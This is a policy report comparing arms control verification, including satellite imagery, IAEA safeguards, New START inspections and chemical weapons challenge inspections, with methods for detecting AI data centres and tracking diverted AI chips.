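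This defence was weak, because the radar's design, location and orientation were poorly suited to space tracking. In January 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualification. But Americans continued to disagree about what the radar was for. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main task was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Defense Department officials thought the site was ideal for directing interceptors. A visit by members of Congress in 1987 did not resolve the question. They thought the radar was poorly suited to directing interceptors or tracking satellites, and took it for an early-warning radar that was still too unfinished to count as a violation.

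Mikhail Gorbachev's government offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain, which the United States considered lawful upgrades of older ones. In 1988 the Soviet government proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on dismantlement, and in September 1989 Gorbachev agreed without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a "clear violation". Demolition was slow, and by February 1993 the taller building was down from 19 storeys to five. Commercial satellite images from 2017 showed that the radar was gone.

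Satellite evidence gave the United States a firm basis for repeating the same demand for six years. Its effect on Soviet policy is harder to judge. Koch and colleagues credit both American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations, and they accept that an older-style Soviet government might have held out longer. American threats were not very consistent. In March 1987 President Reagan called compliance with past agreements a prerequisite for new ones, but nine months later he signed a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

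The likelihood of detection had not deterred the Soviet government either. Russian commentators later said that it had expected the United States to find the radar quickly and treat it as a minor technical breach. Former Soviet officials said they had chosen Krasnoyarsk because a lawful site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have required expensive construction on permafrost. Cost may be the whole explanation, or the military may also have wanted a basis for a nationwide defence, and the images could not show which.

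### Finding an AI data centre from outside

A large AI data centre is hard to hide for some of the same reasons as the radar. It takes years to build, and much of its equipment is outdoors. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the research group's analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They usually start with a lead from a news story, a company announcement or a building permit.

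By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. This figure does not measure how much of that capacity could be detected. Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and gives priority to large ones, so a bigger effort would find more. But Epoch AI relies heavily on documents that a government hiding a data centre would not publish.

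Construction is the easiest stage to observe, because the outside of a building changes much less once it is finished. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its developer, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

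Detection depends heavily on size, which is usually measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use roughly 10 MW. The table shows why detection becomes harder below that.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
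|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary outdoor condensers | A 12-metre container |

The hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips would be right at the limit. That limit comes from one study, in which a program that classifies buildings recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and an intelligence agency might do better.

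The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic, and doubts that analysts could pick out even very large data centres without already knowing where they are. The two judgements are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary large buildings would produce 10,000 false leads in a country with a million of them.

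Electricity records could shorten the list, because a data centre draws a high, steady load. But aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. An outside observer would also need the electricity company's cooperation or a spy to get the records.

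### Hidden data centres

These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the building. *How to Catch a GPU* says that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The paper also uses chip production to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips made, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and could probably trace many of the rest. That would leave around a million that a secret cluster could use.

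Heat might reveal a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay in a narrow temperature range all day because the chips inside are always running. But Wasil and colleagues note that an operator could pump the waste heat into a large body of water. Scher and Thiergart also mention sensors that militaries already use to detect underground construction.

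An operator could also put the whole data centre underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a secret underwater site could support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, when the operator would need pressure vessels, which few manufacturers make, and a cable-laying ship, whose movements others can track. Afterwards, detection would depend more on maintenance visits and underwater microphones. The microphones would work best if the parties agreed to host them in their own waters, but then the method would no longer be purely unilateral. Underground sites are easier to maintain and easier to disguise as mining during construction, but they may be easier to find once finished.

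Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods because a determined state could evade satellites. They add that evasion has its own risks. For example, a government that hired one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres would give more people the chance to report the evasion.

### From cooling fans to chips

Once analysts have found a data centre, they can estimate its power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, estimates the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, and divides the total by a factor that allows for heat from sources other than computers. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Estimates are usually less precise, and Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be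 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW would therefore probably have between about 70 and 140 MW.

Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model gave 1,500 MW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

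Converting a power estimate into computing capacity requires knowing the type of chip. Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is a useful example because outsiders have fewer documents to work with in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts concluded that buildings were operating when they saw coloured smears over the cooling fans, which appear because the blades move while the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. On another date they saw water vapour above the towers. They inferred that the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, partly from company statements and the chips available at the time.

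If that inference were wrong, the estimate of computing power could be off by more than a factor of two. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,200 watts and performs about 2.5 times as many operations as an H100. Under Epoch AI's formula, the rest of the server and the site's other computer equipment raise the total to about 2,100 watts per chip. The same 170 MW would then power enough B200s to match about 200,000 H100s. There is no sign that Horinger contains B200s, which the United States does not normally allow to be sold to China. But an official looking for smuggled chips would want to know whether it did, and could not tell by looking at the fans.

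Observers can also learn little from the building about who uses the chips, since AI developers often rent them under confidential contracts, and even less about what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others. They may be too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treats unusually heavy cooling as a sign of AI and excluded one part of the Horinger campus that lacked it. But neither heavy cooling nor a chip count can show whether the chips train models or serve customers. The amount of computing is also uncertain, because data centres' average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI.

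### Who holds the evidence

A government that monitors another chooses what to publish, and its best evidence may be the hardest to release, because a sharp photograph reveals how good its satellites are and an intercepted message could expose the source. Koch and colleagues found that a classified American report of February 1985 accused the Soviet Union of two possible ABM Treaty violations that the public version left out and the public learned of in December. Until a government releases its evidence, other countries have to take its accusations on trust.

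Commercial satellites reduce this problem for buildings. Anyone willing to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for an image can count the fans at Horinger and dispute the result. For chips and workloads, useful evidence is more likely to come from informants or intercepted messages, which governments can rarely show to others.

The observed state, in turn, has difficulty correcting a wrong estimate. If Huawei thought the estimate for Horinger was wrong, it could publish the real number of chips, but there is no agreed procedure for foreigners to check it. Huawei might also prefer to leave the mistake uncorrected. The Soviet Union could at least answer accusations in the Standing Consultative Commission, although the commission did not resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute.

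Overhead evidence is more effective when there is a clear limit and someone with the power to enforce it. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the company had been offered permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The photographs were persuasive because residents could compare them with a published number. They were taken from an aeroplane, and a foreign government would have needed permission to fly one there.

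No treaty sets such a number for AI data centres or stops a government from hiding them. Wasil and colleagues suggest borrowing the non-interference commitments of US–Russian nuclear treaties, which would make remote sensing more reliable. But if negotiators copied the ABM Treaty's exception for current construction practices, a company could go on building data centres like Amazon's, with no cooling equipment for a satellite to photograph.

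## Inspection and data exchange that the inspected state has accepted

A foreign government would normally need the host state's permission to learn what is inside a data centre that looks ordinary from above. Treaty law also starts from consent. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligation for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts the obligation in writing. Under Article 36, an outside state's consent to receiving a right is presumed unless it indicates otherwise. The United States never ratified the convention but treats many of its rules as customary law.

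If the United States and China agreed to admit each other's inspectors to AI data centres, Malaysia would still have to agree separately before inspectors could enter a Chinese company's data centre there. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem in 1987, when they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Some of the American missiles were in Britain, West Germany, Italy and Belgium, so those governments had to accept Soviet inspectors in separate agreements.

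### How a state can leave

Leaving a treaty is harder than cancelling an ordinary visit, which a host can do the day before. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires the parties to carry out a treaty in good faith. Under Articles 42 and 54, a party may withdraw only as the treaty's terms allow or with the consent of all the others. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the departing state must give 12 months' notice.

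Governments rarely accept arms control on such strict terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice of withdrawal. New START, the 2010 US–Russian treaty, required three months, as does the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons. The departing state must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it decides for itself whether they have. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT a few weeks later.

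An inspection system therefore needs the host's continuing consent as well as its signature. If the host withdraws, the notice period gives the other parties some time to react, and they keep what they have already learned, but they cannot count on access once it ends.

### Checks inside states and checks between them

The nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers who cite "nuclear verification" as a model for AI tend to conflate two practices. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear activity inside a state stays civilian. Arms control verification checks that states comply with agreements between them to limit their weapons, and its form depends on the agreement. It can be as intrusive as the inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty or entirely remote, like the sensor network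 that detects nuclear tests.

According to Panda and McKeon, people writing about AI usually apply the IAEA's approach to the computing used inside a country to train or run AI models. The NPT requires comprehensive IAEA inspection only of states without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states it recognises, including the United States and China, have voluntarily accepted some IAEA inspection at facilities they choose. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for checking many countries that have given something up, but a weaker one for persuading two rivals to open their most valuable sites to each other.

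The distinction between the two is not entirely clear. A state that diverts plutonium breaks a promise to other states, even though the inspectors work for an international agency and examine only activity inside its borders.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state under comprehensive safeguards must declare all its nuclear material and give the IAEA design information about the facilities that hold it. Each facility keeps accounts of its material, and the state reports the totals and any changes. Inspectors check these accounts against the material by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation, and sending samples to a laboratory. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved it.

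Suppose that a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. At the end of the year, the operator and inspectors measure 108 kg. The difference is the *material unaccounted for* (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock) = (100 + 40) − (30 + 108) = 2 kg

The missing 2 kg might have been taken, might be stuck in the pipes, or might be a measurement error. To decide how large a discrepancy should worry them, inspectors use the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of material for which the IAEA cannot rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing. The IAEA also sets a target for how soon it should detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

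| Material | Significant quantity | Usual target for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Reactor fuel enriched to 5% contains 50 kg of uranium-235 per tonne, so 1.5 tonnes of the fuel contain one significant quantity. Critics have long argued that the thresholds are too high. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less.

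By this standard, the 2 kg in the example is a quarter of a significant quantity. Accounting works less well at a large plant. If a facility handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements were accurate to 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA deals with such plants by calculating the material balance more often, keeping inspectors on site and relying more on cameras and seals, but accounting alone still cannot prove that no plutonium has left.

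### What changed after Iraq's secret programme

The larger weakness was material that never entered the accounts. Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities.

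The IAEA could request *special inspections* at other places. In February 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced for the first time that it would leave the NPT, although it later suspended that decision. Because the agency seldom requests special inspections, a request is likely to look like an accusation.

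In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which makes wider access more routine. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, research related to the fuel cycle, the manufacture of certain equipment, and every building at a nuclear site. Inspectors can usually visit the additional places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for an inspection. They can swab surfaces, and a laboratory can then check the swabs for microscopic particles of enriched uranium. Mayhew and colleagues also mention a smaller reform, multiple-entry visas, which prevent a state from delaying an inspection by processing visa applications slowly.

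Even under the Additional Protocol, inspectors have access only to certain places and for certain purposes. The protocol is also voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but a state planning a secret programme has a reason to stay out. Iran applied the protocol without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021.

### One New START inspection from notice to report

New START had a simpler object, since a missile is much easier to count than a solution of plutonium. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* gives its three limits for each side:

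- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not
- 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each deployed bomber as one

Every six months, the United States and Russia exchanged a database showing the number, type and location of the weapons covered by New START. They reported most changes within five days. Each missile and bomber, and certain launchers, had a unique identifier, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* compares to a tag that helps inspectors count every delivery vehicle. Inspectors checked samples of the database, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases for deployed missiles, submarines and bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage depots, repair shops and sites where the host had destroyed weapons.

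The United States gave at least 32 hours' notice before inspecting a Russian base for land-based missiles. The notice included the team's landing time but did not identify the base. The team had up to ten members, all American citizens from a list that Russia had already reviewed. Russia could object to someone on the list only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier breach of the inspection rules. At the airport, Russian escorts examined the team's equipment to make sure it could not collect anything unrelated to the inspection.

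Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base in writing. The Russians then had one hour to stop anyone from removing missiles, or vehicles and containers large enough to hide them. They also had to tell the leader how many deployed missiles were at the base. If fewer than half of those based there were present, the leader could choose another base or go home without using up one of the year's inspections. Otherwise, the Russians had to bring the team to the base within 24 hours of the leader naming it.

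The Russian officers then briefed the team for up to an hour and stated the number of warheads on every deployed missile at the base. The team leader chose one missile to examine only after this briefing, so the Russians had to commit to all the numbers before they knew which one the Americans would test.

The technicians covered the warheads and then opened the front section of the missile. The inspectors could examine the empty covers beforehand, and the covers had to let the inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. The inspectors could also look into one silo that Russia had declared empty, read identifiers and measure missiles. They could not use cameras, so if something remained unclear, the Russians photographed it at the team's request.

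Finally, the team leader and a Russian escort signed two copies of a report in English and Russian. The Americans could record anything ambiguous, the Russians could add an explanation, and each government kept a copy. Neither side's inspectors could publish what they had learned unless both governments agreed. Unresolved questions went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year and kept its work confidential.

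By 1 February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications. A rough calculation shows why a few inspections could be useful. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has secretly put an extra warhead on 40 of them. An inspector who picks one missile at random has a 10% chance of finding an extra warhead. Over ten independent inspections, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. If the country had cheated on only four missiles, the chance would fall to about 10%. But four extra warheads would hardly matter among 1,550, and the country would have to escape detection again every year.

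This sampling depended on a truthful list of missiles and bases, because a missile at a secret base would never have been in the sample. Each side used its own satellites to look for secret bases, and the treaty prohibited interference with those satellites, as the ABM Treaty had. The identifiers also helped, because a missile with a missing or duplicate number would have raised questions wherever an inspector found it.

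### New START after February 2026

The inspections stopped in March 2020, long before the treaty ended, when the two governments agreed to suspend them because of COVID-19. When the United States wanted to resume in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, complaining that sanctions made it difficult for Russian inspectors to travel. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions for exceptional events, such as a natural disaster at a base. According to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, the State Department argued that Russia had misused this clause and had also failed to reschedule a meeting of the commission within the required 45 days.

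In February 2023, Russia announced it was suspending New START. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called this "legally invalid" and maintained that Russia was still bound. The department had a good legal case, because the treaty allowed a party to withdraw but not to suspend it at will. Russia still did not admit American inspectors to its bases. The United States responded by withholding some of its own data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas, so both sides lost information.

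The United States became noticeably less certain of how many warheads Russia had deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official American report's judgment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" for part of 2024. Satellites could help count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties had used in 2021. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the United States had not replied by the expiry date. The United States later turned the offer down and called for a new agreement that would include China.

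No such negotiations were under way in December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The presidents of the United States, Russia and China had met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limiting their arsenals. The two largest nuclear powers currently have no agreed limits on their strategic weapons and no right to inspect each other's bases.

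### Inspectors at the factory gate

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, went further than New START by letting each side keep inspectors permanently at one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. Photographs of a closed canister could not reliably show which missile was inside.

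Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived beside the Votkinsk plant from 1988 and watched its gates day and night. They could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and later had an X-ray machine to examine part of a canister's contents. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. But in March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the new X-ray machine, the Soviets sent missiles out without letting the Americans scan them.

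Under gate monitoring, inspectors check everything of the relevant size that leaves a factory, so detection does not depend on luck as it does with sampling. But gate monitoring covers only the factories named in the agreement, and it requires foreign inspectors to live beside a military plant for years. American inspectors left Votkinsk in December 2009, when the START I treaty on strategic weapons expired. Its successor, New START, instead required each side to notify the other at least 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left a factory, so that the other side could watch by satellite.

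Koch and colleagues point out that the INF Treaty gave the parties three years to destroy their missiles and allowed inspections for ten more, which seemed ample at the time. The inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. A longer inspection period might have made such a violation riskier, but inspectors at Votkinsk would probably have missed this one because a company in Yekaterinburg had developed the missile.

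Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of breaches. The treaty had a commission for disputes like this, but it collapsed in 2019 without a settlement. Mayhew and colleagues argue that governments should use such commissions early and quietly, because public accusations tend to become fixed positions.

### Chemical plants, secrets and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers civilian factories as well as military sites, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may use the same chemicals and equipment as one that makes nerve gas. Member states declare relevant plants, including private ones, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit a selection of them. The companies have not signed the convention, so each government has to pass laws requiring them to cooperate.

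A company may have legitimate secrets, such as a new catalyst, that have nothing to do with weapons. Under *managed access*, the host can protect them while the inspectors look for evidence of a violation. It may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether certain banned or controlled chemicals are present. It may let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of opening every room. If the host withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

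Instruments can provide similar protection. Mayhew and colleagues describe work by the United States, Russia and the IAEA between 1996 and 2002 on an *information barrier* for plutonium from weapons. A detector would measure a sealed object but show only whether it met agreed criteria, such as containing weapons-grade plutonium. The host had to be sure that the device revealed nothing else, and the inspectors had to be sure that the host had not rigged it. The project ended after political interest faded, with questions about authenticating the equipment still unresolved.

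The convention also provides for *challenge inspections*. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, whether or not it is on a list, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival, and they can monitor vehicles that leave. The host can then negotiate over access inside, but must begin to provide some within 108 hours of their arrival. Those four and a half days would be long enough to wash out a reactor, though perhaps not to remove every trace of a chemical from its seals and drains. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

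No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. One reason may be that the accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and might have to reveal intelligence to tell them where to look. When reports of chlorine attacks in Syria emerged in 2014, the OPCW sent a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government's agreement. The possibility of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much from the lack of inspections.

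Some governments also have doubts about being inspected. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if it may threaten national security. Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so such a refusal could still put the United States in breach.

### Iraq after 1991

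South Africa had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted to be believed, so it gave inspectors much broader access in the 1990s. Mayhew and colleagues report that it let the IAEA go "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct the history of the programme. Iraq had to grant similar access in the same decade after losing a war.

UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the terms of a ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with ranges above 150 km, and any material that it could use in nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect and destroy the weapons and missiles, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme. Iraq protested that the terms were unjust but accepted them on 6 April.

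Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by using or threatening force in violation of the UN Charter. Iraq could not use this rule against Resolution 687, which required the inspections, because the resolution was a Security Council decision, not a treaty, and the Council had authorised the war to expel Iraqi forces from Kuwait. Iraq had also agreed to carry out the Council's decisions when it joined the UN decades earlier. The inspections were therefore lawful, but Iraq had freely consented only to that general obligation.

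UNSCOM could go to any site without notice, copy documents, interview staff, install cameras and fly over the country. It supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq persistently obstructed its work. In September 1991 Iraqi forces surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to recover documents about the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons work until 1995, when Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

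Koch and colleagues conclude that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept, and that Iraqi cooperation was unlikely from the start while Saddam remained in power. Their other main example is Weimar Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty. They chose four cases in which states had cheated, so the study cannot show how often coerced agreements succeed. But it offers a plausible reason why very strong legal powers produced so little cooperation in Iraq. Saddam believed his regime's survival was at stake, whereas several members of the Security Council wanted to return to normal trade.

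### Allegations of spying

UNSCOM had few intelligence resources of its own. Governments lent it experts, the United States provided a U-2 aircraft, and UNSCOM inspectors listened to Iraqi communications to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. Some of the units that guarded Saddam also protected the hidden material, so the same intercepted conversation might help an inspector find documents and a foreign government find Saddam.

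In early 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military and security services. Scott Ritter, who had resigned as an inspector in August 1998, made similar accusations. The *Post* later reported that American agents had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's systems without telling the organisation. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that it had spied for any country and said it accepted intelligence help only for its disarmament work. Both accounts can be true if American agencies exploited the inspections without Butler's knowledge.

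The inspectors left Iraq just before American and British forces bombed it in December 1998. The attacks also struck security and military sites unconnected to banned weapons, which made Iraq's complaints about spying more credible to other governments. Koch and colleagues judge that the bombing was counterproductive. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees, whereas many of UNSCOM's had remained on their governments' payrolls. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they get none in return. These changes reduced the risk of misuse but could not remove it, since an inspector could still talk to officials at home.

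### Iraq and the five questions

Iraq was both constrained and inspected, as Russia was under New START, but it had no right to inspect anyone else. It accepted Resolution 687 in writing, but under economic sanctions and with foreign troops on its territory. The power to inspect came from the UN Charter, whereas American end-use checks rest on export law. Unlike a party to a verification treaty, Iraq could not end the inspections by giving notice. The case is best described as compulsory international inspection, which is neither export denial nor ordinary cooperative verification.

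Information from the inspections in Iraq officially went to the inspectors and the Security Council. If newspaper reports were right, some also went secretly to Washington, where Iraq could not see or dispute it. Under New START, by contrast, the Russian escort signed the same report as the American inspector.

The response to suspected Iraqi breaches began with continued sanctions, later included bombing, and ended with the invasion of March 2003. By then UNMOVIC had been inspecting for less than four months and had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Blix still stressed that Iraq had left questions unanswered, while the head of the IAEA put more emphasis on Iraq's compliance. After the invasion, an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. Iraq had done much of this secretly and without proper records, so it could not prove to the inspectors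 that the weapons were gone.

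## Tracking exported AI chips and their users

Incomplete records also make American chip controls hard to enforce, because a buyer can resell a chip and a later owner may send it to China without telling anyone. Export officials call this *diversion*. To detect it, the US government, chip companies and researchers have proposed or begun to use monitoring software, data centre visits, checks on customers who rent chips remotely, and timed messages that show roughly where a chip is.

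### How many chips reach China illegally

According to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET at Georgetown University, AI chips are indisputably reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but the exact number is unknown. A widely cited estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence was mostly indirect. Both the rules and the supply of chips have changed since then, so the estimate is a poor guide to 2026.

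Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or 4% of the median estimate for 2024. The comparison is rough because the network was also active in 2025, but it suggests that prosecutors find only a small part of the trade.

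In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was no evidence of chip diversion. But on 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia has better sales records than any outside researcher and a commercial reason to play the problem down, so the admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, but not of its scale.

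Huang was more guarded about Nvidia's own conduct. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That could be true even if customers diverted many chips after the sale. Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia that the US government is investigating. Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but he promised to keep investigating and to cooperate with the government.

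The committee was worried about remote access to chips as well as smuggling. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips could be at their licensed locations, so a location check would not detect the remote use.

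### Timing a chip's reply

*Location verification* tests whether a chip is in the country or at the site where it should be. In the version CSET prefers, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signed reply is a form of *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, state or workload. It shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

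No signal can outrun light, so the measured time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The signal has to travel there and back, which is why the formula divides by two:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If a reply takes 10 ms and the whole connection is ordinary fibre, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per ms, and radio signals through air are almost as fast, so the limit for any connection is 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km. An official who needed to be certain would have to use the larger figure.

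| Round-trip time | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run in straight lines and the network equipment and the chip need time to respond. If these response delays took up 4 of the 10 ms, the chip would be within 600 km by fibre, but the server cannot measure how much of the time was delay. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because the network may have been busy.

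The limit's usefulness also depends on geography. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore would rule out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out China, which leaves very little time for the chip to compute its signature.

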